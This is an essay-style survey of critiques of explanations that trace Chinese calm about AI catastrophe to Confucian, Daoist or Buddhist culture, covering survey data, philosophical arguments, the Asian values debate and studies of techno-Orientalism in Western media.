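# Critiques of cultural and Orientalist explanations of Chinese attitudes to AI risk

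## The cultural explanations and the terms of the dispute

People in China seem to worry less about artificial intelligence than people in the United States do. Some writers attribute the difference to Chinese culture, either to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism themselves or to a habit of mind that these traditions left behind. Critics reply that this explanation treats people in a large and divided society as if they all thought alike, and that it draws heavily on old Western ideas about the East.

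*Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times article from March 2026 that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted in full, cited a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China, but only 35% of Americans, said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. (A doomer is someone who expects advanced AI to end in disaster.) As with other such polls, the question may not mean the same thing to both groups (a lack of measurement equivalence), and respondents under social or political pressure may state an opinion they do not privately hold (preference falsification). Even at face value, the figures do not measure fear of an AI catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Someone can think that AI will do good on balance and still fear such a catastrophe. A risk attitude, in the full sense, includes how likely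 and how serious a person thinks a danger is and what they would give up to avoid it.

The article explained the optimism by the everyday usefulness of AI, state promotion and censorship, and the experience of fast modernisation. It did not invoke Confucius, and neither did Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), in which the state news agency suggested practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society accustomed to rapid change. Culture entered the Times's coverage in September with Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, which opened by suggesting that Beijing might answer a rogue AI by simply pulling the plug. Later in the article, according to a summary in the Russian daily Vedomosti (2026), the head of AI safety at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, appealed to the old idea of the unity of heaven and humanity to argue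 that if people are part of nature, AI looks more like something to coexist with than an outside force that might rebel.

### Four things that "Chinese attitudes" can mean

"Chinese attitudes to AI risk" may refer to the public mood, the beliefs of Chinese scientists, the safety practices of frontier developers (companies and institutes that train models at or near the most capable level), or state policy. A cause that affects one of these may not affect another.

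Some Chinese parents told the Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that they let their children use AI toys because they believe the government would not permit the models to produce anything harmful. Such trust may well explain why these parents are calm, but it cannot explain why a regulator would be, since regulators have no higher authority to rely on.

Chinese scientists and officials have also differed over AI risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, traced how some of China's most influential scientists began to think about catastrophic risk when outsiders could not tell whether the government shared their concern. Senior leaders spoke of keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but the context suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control. The first hint of a change in policy language came in September 2021, when an expert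 committee of the science ministry issued a set of ethical norms. Scientists and officials shared the same classical heritage, so that heritage alone cannot explain the difference between them.

A developer's beliefs about AI can differ from how he acts. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips. Liu expects AI to match his own work within six months to a year, and he fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He keeps working because other companies' models would end his career anyway if he slowed down. Liu is only one person, and he is not writing about extinction. Still, even a complete explanation of where his fears come from would leave out the competition between companies, which by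 his own account determines how he acts.

A cultural disposition to calm cannot by itself explain Chinese state policy, because officials have warned about the dangers of AI as well as dismissed concerns about them. In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body released a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found growing concern over loss of control. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a newer framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. Yet in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that put social stability first and, as Thorbecke observes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, did not mention human extinction. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that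 in the same month Xi Jinping said AI must stay under human control, while his foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

### What the cultural writers claim

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, gives the most developed philosophical account in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Her central idea is non-anthropocentrism, the view that humans are neither separate from nature nor above it. She finds it in the *I Ching*, the ancient Book of Changes, with its trinity of heaven, earth and man, and in the Confucian and Daoist thought that drew on that book. Buddhists go further and treat humans as one kind of sentient being among equals.

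On this view, people who never thought of themselves as the highest beings have always lived beside others more capable than they are in some respects, so the prospect of a superior machine offends them less. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, and a digital mind might be just another super-being. Song adds that all three traditions accept change as normal, and that all three ask people to cultivate themselves, which shifts attention from the machine to the character of whoever builds it.

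She offers this explanation tentatively. Non-anthropocentrism is "probably" why there has been less panic in the East, openness to change is "another likely reason", and a further sentence begins with "perhaps". She also reports that many Chinese philosophers worry about the loss of human autonomy and, in the long run, of purpose, and that Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests. She even finds a reason for restraint in non-anthropocentrism, since AI is not a natural development and respect for nature may therefore require people to guide it and sometimes suppress it.

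Two features of Song's essay bear on the criticisms of it. First, one reason she gives for the calm is that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will surpass human intelligence. This is a forecast, and it would calm anyone who held it, anywhere. Second, the line under the title refers to "some Chinese philosophers", but by the end of the section on change the essay describes "the Chinese" as less alarmed, though her evidence is about philosophers and their texts.

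In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Daniel Bell (2026), a political theorist who writes from China, uses "Confucian Communism" to describe the country's mainstream political culture, which is officially Marxist but relies increasingly on the Confucian tradition for its legitimacy. He asks how design should reflect the Confucian ideal of humane and harmonious relations, beginning in the family, and the communist ideal of creative work once machines do the drudgery. He welcomes self-driving cars because they free people to talk to their loved ones or to paint. He suggests that robot carers might be made ugly on purpose so that patients don't grow attached to them, and he considers AI teachers at best a necessary second choice where no human teacher is available. These are recommendations, though they could easily be mistaken for evidence of Chinese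 attitudes to AI risk. Bell doesn't discuss how likely Chinese people think an AI catastrophe is. He also calls both traditions diverse and complex, and thinks other societies might find his proposals useful.

In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne compare eight ethical principles from a Chinese government committee with seven requirements from the European Union's expert group. They argue that the similarity between the lists is misleading, because the Chinese principles draw on Confucian ideas of virtuous authority and harmony, and the European ones on the Enlightenment's concern with protecting the individual. The wording partly supports this, since AI "must" be fair under the European requirements, while under the Chinese principles developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". But this does not show that Confucianism is the reason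 for the softer wording, which a government eager for growth might also choose.

Fung and Etienne draw on several other factors to explain the public's attitudes. One is trust in government, which they attribute partly to Confucian respect for the heads of state and family and partly to decades of economic growth. Another is media that follow a national AI strategy. A third is limited exposure to science fiction. Mainland China was mostly closed to the outside world before the 1980s, so its readers missed the dystopias and rebellious machines that Western audiences grew up on. Their one remark on existential risk is that the Chinese population has had little appetite for pondering it since the early 1990s. The remark follows a sentence about growth and foreign travel. Confucianism would not easily explain an attitude that recent, and they do not quite claim that it does.

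Fung and Etienne also discuss Japan, which is hard to fit into any simple explanation. It has a similar Buddhist and Confucian inheritance, but the Japanese have relatively low trust in their government and a popular culture that is notably fond of apocalyptic stories. They are still fairly optimistic about AI, which Fung and Etienne attribute to long familiarity with robots in factories and hospitals. So a Confucian heritage does not guarantee trust in government, and people can apparently be optimistic about AI without that trust.

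### Strong and weak versions

A cultural explanation traces a group's attitude back to its inherited philosophy, religion, stories or habits of thought. In the strong version, culture is the main cause, so a China with the same heritage but different politics and a different place in the technology race would feel much the same about AI. In the weak version, culture is one influence among several.

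Jan Krikke comes closest to the strong version of the cultural explanation. Writing in Asia Times, he calls the motivation behind China's approach "less ideological than civilizational" and traces it to a tradition that treats intelligence as continuous with nature. He also says, though, that Chinese calm reflects trust in the social system's ability to coordinate, which sounds more like a political explanation. Arnaud Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI?*, argues that a large share of Westerners' anxiety comes from assuming that intelligence is what makes them human, an assumption he says Chinese thought never made. But his leading example of a Chinese thinker, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, is also worried about AI and holds that giving it human values might be suicidal.

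Fung and Etienne fit the weak version, as does the September article in the Times, which lists culture alongside confidence in state control and suspicion of American motives. Song is harder to place because she qualifies her claims enough to fit the weak version, but gives no political or commercial cause alongside culture.

Different evidence counts against the strong and weak versions. Wide disagreement among Chinese people who share a heritage counts heavily against the strong version but hardly at all against the weak one. The weak version is safer because it is a smaller claim. Unless its defenders specify how much culture contributes, and to whose attitudes, it is difficult to think of a finding that would count against it.

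### The critics' vocabulary

Critics use the term "culturalism" for explanations that treat culture as the main cause of a group's behaviour and neglect politics, economics and institutions. Essentialism is the mistake of explaining what a group's members do by a fixed inner nature that they supposedly share. The two often occur together, but a writer can commit either alone. A historian who thought that culture decided everything, but that each generation fought over it and remade it, would be a culturalist but not an essentialist. Selina Xu warns against essentialism in *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, published in The Ideas Letter, where she asks readers not to take China's vision of AI for a "static monolith", though she generalises freely about the Chinese psyche.

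Orientalism once meant the scholarly study of Asia. Edward Said, a Palestinian-American literary scholar, gave the word its present sense in *Orientalism* (1978). He argued that European and later American scholars, novelists and administrators had built up a shared picture of "the Orient" as the West's opposite: passive, timeless and much the same everywhere. Because each writer relied on the authority of earlier ones, the picture could persist even among writers who had met the people it described. It also helped Europeans define themselves and made their rule over the East seem natural. Said's argument did not require every sentence in this literature to be false or its writers to be hostile, and many of them admired what they described. A picture of the Chinese as serene and harmonious is therefore as open to the charge of Orientalism as a picture of them as sinister.

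Said wrote chiefly about the Arab and Islamic world, and others have applied his argument to attitudes to AI risk. His critics complained that he made "the West" as uniform as the Orientalists had made the East. The same complaint applies to a critic of Orientalist explanations who says that "Westerners" fear AI because of *Frankenstein*, since that claim essentializes several hundred million people.

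Techno-Orientalism is the form of Orientalism that depicts East Asians as machine-like, hyper-technological or threatening because of their technology. The media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins developed the idea in the 1990s, when Japan was the object of Western unease. Older Orientalism associated the East with the past and techno-Orientalism associates it with the future, but both treat the East as uniform and as the West's opposite. Self-Orientalism is the use of such images by Asian states or authors to describe themselves, whether out of pride or to attract foreign attention. The term does not apply to a Chinese author merely for explaining Chinese thought through the *I Ching*. Song remarks that a human-centred mindset is now prevalent in industrialising China, so she clearly does not think her society is timeless.

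### The three parts of the objection

The case against the cultural explanation consists of three separate complaints. Few authors make all three, and each needs a different kind of support.

Critics who say that cultural explanations essentialize Chinese attitudes are claiming that those attitudes vary. The natural evidence for this is disagreement among people who share the tradition. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*, for example, describes officials and experts who doubt the economic promise of AI and worry about labour and safety. But Chinese opinion might be very mixed and still differ on average from American opinion, partly because of culture.

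Critics who say the cultural explanation ignores incentives are proposing rival causes. A contributor to the policy site Lawfare describes AI in China as primarily a state-led initiative, in which experts may advise and citizens may voice concerns but neither group exerts independent pressure. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese companies have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe AI is still far from improving itself beyond human control. If that is correct, their calm follows from a technical judgement that an American engineer in the same position might share. To refute the strong version of the cultural explanation, a critic must show that causes like these are the main reason for Chinese attitudes, not just that they exist.

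The complaint that the cultural explanation repeats old tropes is about where the explanation comes from and why it persuades people. The contrast between a harmonious, collective East and an anxious, individualist West is much older than AI, and readers who have met it many times may accept it on thin evidence. That is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it does not make the explanation false, because a stereotype can be right about a particular case. A critic who shows only where the idea came from has not yet addressed why Chinese people think what they do.

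## The philosophical objection: can a tradition explain an attitude?

Some critics doubt that an inherited philosophy can explain an attitude to AI, whoever offers the explanation and whatever their motives. The argument has four steps, which philosophers and sociologists have set out separately, mostly in writing about other subjects.

1. "Confucianism" and "Chinese philosophy" each cover rival schools and conflicting texts, so a writer can find a passage to suit almost any attitude.
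2. A tradition that stays the same cannot by itself explain an attitude that changes.
3. An ancient text can influence a living engineer or voter only if something carries its ideas to them, so whoever offers a cultural explanation must say what does.
4. If a writer's only evidence for a cultural trait is the attitude that the trait is supposed to explain, the explanation is circular.

If all four steps hold, a writer who cites Confucius or the *I Ching* has not yet explained why many people in China are calm about AI, though culture may still make a difference.

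### Rival schools and convenient passages

The *Zhuangzi*, one of the founding texts of Daoism, has a story about a gardener who refuses to use a labour-saving device. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, sees him watering his plots by hand and tells him about the well-sweep, a pivoted pole that draws up water in a constant stream. The gardener turns red with anger. He says his master taught him that machines give people hearts like machines, and that the Way cannot dwell in such a heart. He already knows about the well-sweep but would be ashamed to use it.

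Bing Song draws on Daoism to explain why the Chinese seem not to dread AI. But according to an extract from the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (Big Think, 2025), early members of the schools she relies on often rebuked machines, so the same tradition could readily be used to explain dread. The extract also has plenty of material for explaining the absence of dread. Daoist alchemists ate metals and crystals, hoping to acquire a lasting body. The Mohists, who sided with craftsmen, attacked the Confucian ideal of transmitting old knowledge rather than creating new things. But Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century Neo-Confucian who wrote about physics and medicine, saw no conflict between Confucius and technology.

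Even the chapter that contains the gardener's story is hard to cite against technology. In the Chinese Text Project's edition of *Heaven and Earth*, the opening lines give technical skill a respectable place, though the lowest, in an order that rises through practical affairs, duty, virtue and the Way to Heaven. When Zigong tells Confucius about meeting the gardener, Confucius replies that the man must be a follower of "Sire Chaos", which is not obviously praise.

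Europeans have also resisted new techniques and devices. Many people in western Europe resisted Hindu-Arabic numerals. A nineteenth-century German critic of photography called even the wish to capture fleeting images blasphemous, arguing that God made man in his own image and no machine could capture that image. An observer at the time could have used genuine quotations in a learned essay on why Christians would never accept the camera, and the prediction would still have been wrong.

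Paul D'Ambrosio (2025), an American philosopher who teaches in Shanghai, draws a third attitude from Daoism in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*. He reads the *Zhuangzi* and the *Daodejing* as lessons in how little anyone can know or control, and he uses them to argue against the hope that AI will let people predict and manage everything. He also warns against consulting the classics for a verdict on AI. They don't discuss it, and he thinks it is a mistake to assume they hold a definite answer on any matter they don't discuss. The warning applies to the critics too, since the *Zhuangzi*'s story of a gardener who despised a well-sweep is poor evidence that Daoists would fear a language model.

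Confucians have also disagreed about policy on Confucian grounds. The Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale* describes a Song dynasty dispute in which the chancellor Wang Anshi pressed state loans on nearly all taxpayers and presented them as help for the poor. Sima Guang, Su Shi and other Confucians objected that officials should be the people's teachers, not their moneylenders. The essay bases a Confucian case against mass data collection on their objection, but a follower of Wang could presumably make a Confucian case for it.

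Song argues that the rival schools still share non-anthropocentrism, and their disagreement about machines doesn't refute that. But even if every Chinese school held this belief, it might not make anyone calm about AI, which is the next step in her reasoning. Nothing in the story suggests that the gardener thinks humans stand above nature, yet he rejects the machine.

### A fixed cause and a changing attitude

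An unchanging tradition can explain a lasting difference between countries but not a change in attitudes. Chinese respondents to the KPMG survey might remain more optimistic than Americans for decades because of their heritage, but that heritage could not explain why either country's figure rose or fell from one survey to the next. Nor did the classics change in the early 1990s, to which Fung and Etienne date the public's lack of appetite for existential questions, or in the 2020s, when official Chinese documents began to mention loss of control.

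Defenders of cultural explanations have two answers. The first is that a constant can matter in combination with something else. A heritage might determine how people respond to a new event, such as a frightening demonstration by an AI company, just as the dryness of grass determines whether a match sets it on fire. This suggestion is reasonable, but it supports only the weak version of the explanation. Researchers could test it by looking at how countries with a similar heritage, such as Japan and South Korea, responded to the same event.

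The second answer is that traditions change. Buddhism came to China from abroad, and Tan Sitong, a nineteenth-century reformer deeply influenced by modern Buddhism, saw Confucian philosophy at work in electromagnetic communication. A changing tradition could explain a changing attitude, but the writer would then need evidence of a recent change in Chinese thought, which the age of the *I Ching* does not provide.

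### From the text to the engineer

A researcher at a Chinese AI company may never have opened the *I Ching*. If its ideas affect how she thinks about a rogue machine, they must have reached her indirectly, perhaps through her parents, her school or the laws her employer has to obey. Her language might also make some distinctions more natural to her than others.

The sociologist Omar Lizardo, in *The shallowness of deep culture or the deepness of shallow culture?*, distinguishes culture that works "from the inside-out", because people have absorbed it, from culture that works "from the outside-in", as part of their surroundings. An engineer's belief in harmony with nature would be an example of the first. If she had no such belief but followed safety rules that officials wrote with Confucian ideals in mind, that would be an example of the second. Interviews or psychological tests might support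 a claim about her beliefs, but a claim about the rules would need a history of how officials came to write them.

The imperial examinations, which became firmly established under the Song dynasty (960–1279), made ambitious men throughout China study the same few Confucian texts in the same way. The Berggruen Institute's essay compares China with Japan before 1868, where scholars also revered Confucius but had no imperial examination to pass. They could use their time as they liked, and Takebe Katahiro worked out a version of calculus independently of Newton and Leibniz. The essay suggests that the examinations, rather than Confucianism itself, may be to blame for the stagnation of Chinese science. One mathematician is weak evidence for so large a claim, but if the comparison is even roughly right, the same texts had different effects depending on the institutions around them.

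The example also supports cultural explanations, since it shows that old books can shape how a governing class thinks. But China abolished the examinations in 1905, so anyone offering a cultural explanation of attitudes in 2026 has to identify what now transmits the tradition. The school curriculum and the training of party officials are two candidates. Either would make the explanation partly political, because the state decides what schools and party academies teach.

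### Inferring the culture from the attitude

If the only evidence that the Chinese have a harmonious outlook is that they are calm about AI, then the outlook is just another name for the calm and cannot explain it. In *Culture in Action*, the sociologist Ann Swidler (1986) found a related fault in Talcott Parsons's theory of values, which dominated American sociology in the mid-twentieth century. She argued that Parsons treated values as the essence of a society, which shaped everything else but was itself shaped by nothing, rather than as doctrines, rituals or myths, whose histories scholars can study.

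A writer can avoid circular reasoning by finding evidence of the trait in something other than attitudes to AI. Song uses philosophical texts, but she then has to explain how they influence the public. A better test would be to measure the trait in individuals and see whether those who have more of it worry less about AI than their neighbours do.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and three colleagues (2020) made a similar criticism of discussions of AI ethics, writing that claims about how Eastern and Western values differ often depend on unexamined concepts and lack empirical support. Their main example is the claim that people in China value privacy less. But Americans and Europeans also differ over privacy, and the Chinese government had by then banned more than a hundred apps for misusing personal data. Translation can also mislead. In its 2017 AI plan, China aimed to become "a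 primary AI innovation center", which some English versions changed to "the world's primary" centre. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industry by 2030.

They concluded that misunderstandings do more to undermine trust between the regions, relative to real disagreements, than people often suppose. They did not deny that deep disagreements exist, for instance about the relationship between the individual and the state. Their paper was about cooperation on ethics and governance, so it is not direct evidence about fear of an AI catastrophe. They also did not measure how much mistrust each cause produces. Their examples do show how a supposed difference in values can become widely accepted before anyone has checked it.

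Two of the four steps, diversity and constancy, count only against the strong version of the cultural explanation. The other two, the demands for a mechanism and for independent evidence, apply even to a writer who gives culture a small part. These demands leave either version unsupported until someone produces the evidence, but they don't refute it.

### The Asian values debate

A similar argument over human rights took place in the 1990s. At a United Nations conference in Vienna in 1993, Singapore's foreign minister warned that universal ideals of rights could hide real diversity, and the Chinese delegation pressed for regional differences to be taken into account. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, argued that East Asians had a fundamentally different idea of society and government from Westerners. Supporters held that "Asian values" put order and discipline before personal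 freedom.

The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, replied that about 60% of the world's people live in Asia and that no set of values distinguishes them from everyone else. He thought that seeing them as a unit reflected a European perspective. Even single countries were mixed. His almanac listed 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists in Japan, out of a population of 124 million, because many Japanese were both.

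Sen then turned to Confucius, whom the champions of Asian values quoted most. Asked how to serve a prince, Confucius advised, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." When a governor praised a man who had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep, Confucius answered that among his people fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that this was integrity. Loyalty to the family could therefore conflict with obedience to the state. This complicates Fung and Etienne's explanation, which traces Chinese trust in government partly to a Confucian respect for the heads of family and state.

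Sen also thought that people read present-day values back into the past. Personal liberty for everyone is a fairly recent idea in the West as well, and he doubted that Confucius was more authoritarian than Plato or Augustine. Parts of the idea appeared early in many places. The Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts on tolerance carved in stone in the third century BC, and in the 1590s, when the Inquisition was still persecuting heretics in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that people could change their religion as they pleased. A critic of the cultural explanation could similarly argue that the West's supposedly ancient fear of thinking machines is a present-day attitude read back into the past.

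Not all of Sen's case carries over to AI. His opponents said that Asian traditions lacked a commitment to freedom, a claim that a few counter-examples can refute. Writers on AI usually claim only that people in China worry less on the whole, and examples of worried Chinese thinkers cannot refute that. Much of Sen's lecture was also about what governments ought to do. He would not have thought that a government could justly imprison people who valued liberty, even if most of the country cared little for it.

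Sen allowed that Asian societies might share some features despite their variety. In an earlier essay, the Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values* (1996), he said that cultural comparisons based on real history could be extremely interesting. But he rejected the grand dichotomy between Asian and European values. *The Asian Values Debate and the Moral Synthesis Goals of Comparative Philosophy* similarly argues that some Chinese favour liberty and democracy, some people in Vermont favour the death penalty, and much of what either group says to its neighbours resembles what people in the two societies say to each other.

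### Culture as an excuse

Governments had a practical reason to insist on cultural difference, because it helped them deflect criticism. In *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights*, Xiaorong Li (2004) quotes a 1991 Chinese government white paper as saying that human rights fall "by and large" within each state's sovereignty. Claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can be useful in a similar way. According to Big Think's extract, they may serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

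The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong takes up this danger in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020). He argues that people who want to ignore an ethical demand on AI can appeal to local culture in two ways. They can say that the culture lacks the value in question, for example that people in a certain country don't care about privacy, or that it has a competing value, such as a belief that state intervention is good. Wong was not writing about AI catastrophe, but a company could use the same excuse there by saying that it needs fewer precautions because its customers aren't afraid.

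Wong gives cultural values an essential place in the proposal to govern AI by universal human rights, for both practical and philosophical reasons. He faults the proposal's supporters for neglecting cultural diversity, which human rights theorists have long taken seriously. The approach may not apply straightforwardly outside the West, and he thinks it is open to criticism as philosophically incomplete without an account of culture. He objects to the misuse of cultural claims, which can happen even when the claims are true.

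This advice is hard to follow without falling back on the old contrasts. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna, agrees with Wong that a human rights framework takes too little account of culture, but adds that mere difference should not become an excuse. He prefers ethical pluralism, in which people from different cultures look for common ground through dialogue rather than fixing it in advance. But his example of a cultural difference is "individual privacy in Europe versus collective harmony in East Asia", and he gives no evidence for either half.

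### Culture as a stock of tools

Swidler's own theory is probably the best reply to the four steps. She describes culture as a "tool kit" of symbols, stories, rituals and world-views, from which people take what they need for the problem they face. Culture also supplies habits and skills that make some courses of action easier than others.

Swidler illustrates the idea with a debate about poverty in the United States. Some scholars held that poor people stayed poor because they had different values, while others replied that they had the same values but fewer opportunities. In surveys, poor young people said they valued education and planned to go to college. Swidler thought this did not settle whether their culture was different. A young man from a slum who is asked why he isn't pursuing a middle-class career might answer "Who, me?" rather than "I don't want that life." He shares the goal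 but has never learned the manners and know-how that would make it seem possible.

A Chinese engineer and an American engineer might be equally anxious to avoid a catastrophe but know different ways to prevent it. One might sign an open letter, and the other might join a standards committee. A survey that recorded only how worried they were would miss this difference.

On this theory, people find different tools in the same kit, so the *Zhuangzi* can support both fear and calm, and attitudes can change while the old texts stay the same. But the theory does little to support the claim that the Chinese are calm because of Daoism. A tool kit that contains both the gardener's anger and the Daoist immortals does not determine which of them a person will use, so anyone making that claim still has to explain why people choose one over the other now.

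Swidler's objection also applies to critics who would replace culture with incentives. She thinks explanations by interest share the fault of explanations by values, because both treat people as choosing each act separately to get what they want, when people actually build on ways of acting they already have. She also distinguishes settled periods from unsettled ones. In unsettled periods, explicit ideologies govern what people do, and the opportunities open to people determine which ideologies last. If AI has begun such a period in China, Confucian, techno-optimist and catastrophist ideas may all find followers for a while, and politics and money will strongly influence which survive.

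### When the critic's own assumptions are Western

A critic who denies that culture has any influence may make a different mistake by treating American fear of AI as the normal human reaction. The critic will then try to explain only Chinese calm, by looking for whatever has suppressed the fear, even though American attitudes also have causes.

*Lost in Translation* (2026), an interview study, gives some support to this worry. For the people interviewed, the meanings of bias, privacy, fairness and transparency depended on local norms and the conditions in which they lived. They complained that existing frameworks for AI ethics assumed a Western, individualist understanding. This finding is about ethical terms and might not extend to human extinction, whose meaning may vary less than that of fairness.

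Fung and Etienne suggest another way culture could matter. They think ethical pluralism is more about which questions people think worth asking than about different answers to a common question. A Confucian who asks what a robot carer will do to the bond between parents and children may not be considering extinction at all, so he is not giving a calm answer to an American's question about it. His tradition would then have influenced what he worries about, but it would still be unclear how frightened he would be if he did consider extinction.

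## Studies of media and policy language: the charge of Orientalism

Western writers had stock images of China long before anyone asked about Chinese attitudes to AI. Some scholars use discourse analysis to study how much newspapers, generals and government commissions draw on these images when they write about Chinese technology. They gather texts and examine which words occur together, which metaphors the writers choose and what the writers assume without argument. Some count expressions, while others closely interpret a smaller number of passages.

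Discourse analysis can show how a group of writers portrays China, but not whether the portrayal is accurate. Finding out whether readers believe it requires asking them. Such analysis can therefore support the complaint that cultural explanations repeat old tropes, but it cannot explain why people in China seem calm about AI.

### The arms race as a clash of civilizations

Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) examines American talk of an AI "arms race" with China. McInerney followed the coverage during 2022 and 2023 for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that was compiling a timeline of arms-race rhetoric. She set up daily Google alerts for eight phrases, such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", skimmed the headlines and saved the relevant articles, mostly from US media. She quoted and interpreted passages rather than counting them. She treats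 race as a structure of power that affects what sounds sensible in politics, so a general or a columnist can repeat a racial image without holding racist beliefs.

McInerney first finds that Americans often present the competition with China as one between civilizations rather than between two states. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had predicted in 1993 that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be cultural. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government, called the contest with China a "value competition". Two years later Richard Moore, an Air Force general, said that American society was Judeo-Christian and had a moral compass, and added, "Not everybody does." Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, wanted AI built with "American Values" and gave opposition to discrimination as an obvious example. McInerney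 finds this ironic given American slavery.

One of her examples is a cultural explanation of a Chinese attitude. In 2019 the journalist Craig Smith suggested that China's advantage in AI might go back to Confucius, whose philosophy discouraged individualism and so left the government free to collect people's data. Citizens might complain about controls on their liberties, he wrote, but they accepted them "with a docility that surprises Western observers". Smith links the attitudes of a modern public directly to a philosopher of the fifth century BC, as some explanations of Chinese calm about AI do. The Chinese government's bans on apps that misused personal data don't fit his account very well.

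McInerney also finds that the coverage revives images of Asians as devious and brutal, which Americans had earlier applied to Japan. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japanese industry would overtake their own. In 1982 two men from the Detroit car industry told Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman with no connection to Japanese cars, that they were out of work because of him, and then beat him to death. McInerney's term "Yellow Techno-Peril" joins techno-Orientalism to the "Yellow Peril", the older fear that Asians would overrun the West. She sees the same suspicion of people of Chinese descent in the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. According to *MIT Technology Review*, 88% of the people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage.

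The comparison with Japan is useful because Japan was a democracy and an American ally. Hostility to communism cannot explain what Americans said about Japan, so it is unlikely to fully explain similar language about China. But Japan was also a serious competitor, and people may speak harshly of any competitor that seems to be winning.

McInerney's method doesn't show how common this language is. Most of her search phrases paired China with the United States or named an arms race, so the alerts were bound to produce articles about rivalry, and she doesn't compare them with coverage of any other country's AI. Some of her readings are also strained. Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council think tank, wrote that the Soviet satellite Sputnik had awakened America's "animal spirits". McInerney takes this as an image of struggle between species, but economists have used the phrase for business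 confidence since Keynes. The remarks by Moore and Smith are better evidence because they need no such interpretation.

She says explicitly that she does not analyse how AI is used, created or represented in China, and her findings are about Americans. She advises journalists and officials to explain Chinese policies by political and economic incentives, and by racial ideologies, rather than by inherent cultural difference, and to keep criticising abuses such as the state's violence against Uyghurs. The advice may well be right, but a study of American news coverage cannot show that incentives are the better explanation.

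### Digital Orientalism

Maximilian Mayer, a scholar of international relations, introduced the term "digital Orientalism" for Western portrayals of China's digital technology as abnormal and threatening. Mahoney (2022), in *China's Rise as an Advanced Technological Society*, describes it as the last of three stages in Western views of China. From the early nineteenth century until about 1978, Westerners mostly saw China as backward. They then saw it as still inferior but likely to become a liberal democracy like their own countries, a view that Mahoney, following Daniel Vukovich, calls Sinological Orientalism. From about 2017, after that expectation had failed, they came to see China as a technological power determined to follow a different course and dangerous to the US-led order.

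If this history is roughly right, Western images of China have depended partly on what Westerners hoped for or feared at the time. China also changed greatly over those two centuries, and Mahoney does not try to separate the two causes. He says he has not discussed whether fear of Chinese technology is in some way justified, although he calls the American case for blacklisting the telecoms company Huawei "complete nonsense".

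Mahoney, who teaches in Shanghai, also offers his own cultural explanation. Western critics of technology, from Kierkegaard to Heidegger and Foucault, saw it mostly as a threat to authentic human life. Confucians, he argues, wanted people to perfect technique in the form of ritual, and Chinese Marxists saw technological development as a necessary step in human progress, so the rise of a technological society does not horrify most Chinese. This resembles the contrast between an anxious West and a comfortable East that other critics of Orientalism reject. Mahoney also gives a political reason, that technological weakness had exposed China to foreign domination.

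His main example of this comfort soon went out of date. In June 2022 he described broad popular support for the government's zero-covid testing, tracking and lockdowns. That November, people in several Chinese cities protested against these controls, and in December the government abandoned most of them.

A smaller study shows how easily the choice of articles can bias this kind of research. In *A Discourse Analysis on Fox News' Coverage of China's Technological Rise*, Cordova and de Castro (2024) started with about 400 articles and chose 50 from between April and November 2023 as representative examples of techno-Orientalist expression. They found the idea of China "rising" in 33 of the 50 and "economic domination" in 30, but because of how they chose the articles, these figures do not show how common such language is on Fox News. They also miscalculated the share of articles with a "Yellow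 Peril" theme, giving 17 of the 50 as 16% rather than 34%.

Cordova and de Castro's categories are also very broad. They count mentions of human rights as negative expressions, although a reporter may mention human rights because someone has violated them. They interpret a headline about a Chinese and Russian misinformation campaign as techno-Orientalist, but Fox described Russia in the same words. Ordinary hostility towards a rival government could explain much of what they found.

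### How China acquired a social credit score

In October 2018 US Vice President Mike Pence called China's social credit system "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Other Western politicians and commentators described a single score that rose or fell with everything a citizen did. Emmanouilidou and Matsakis (2019), who investigated the system for the radio programme The World and the magazine *Wired*, reported that much of this narrative was outright false.

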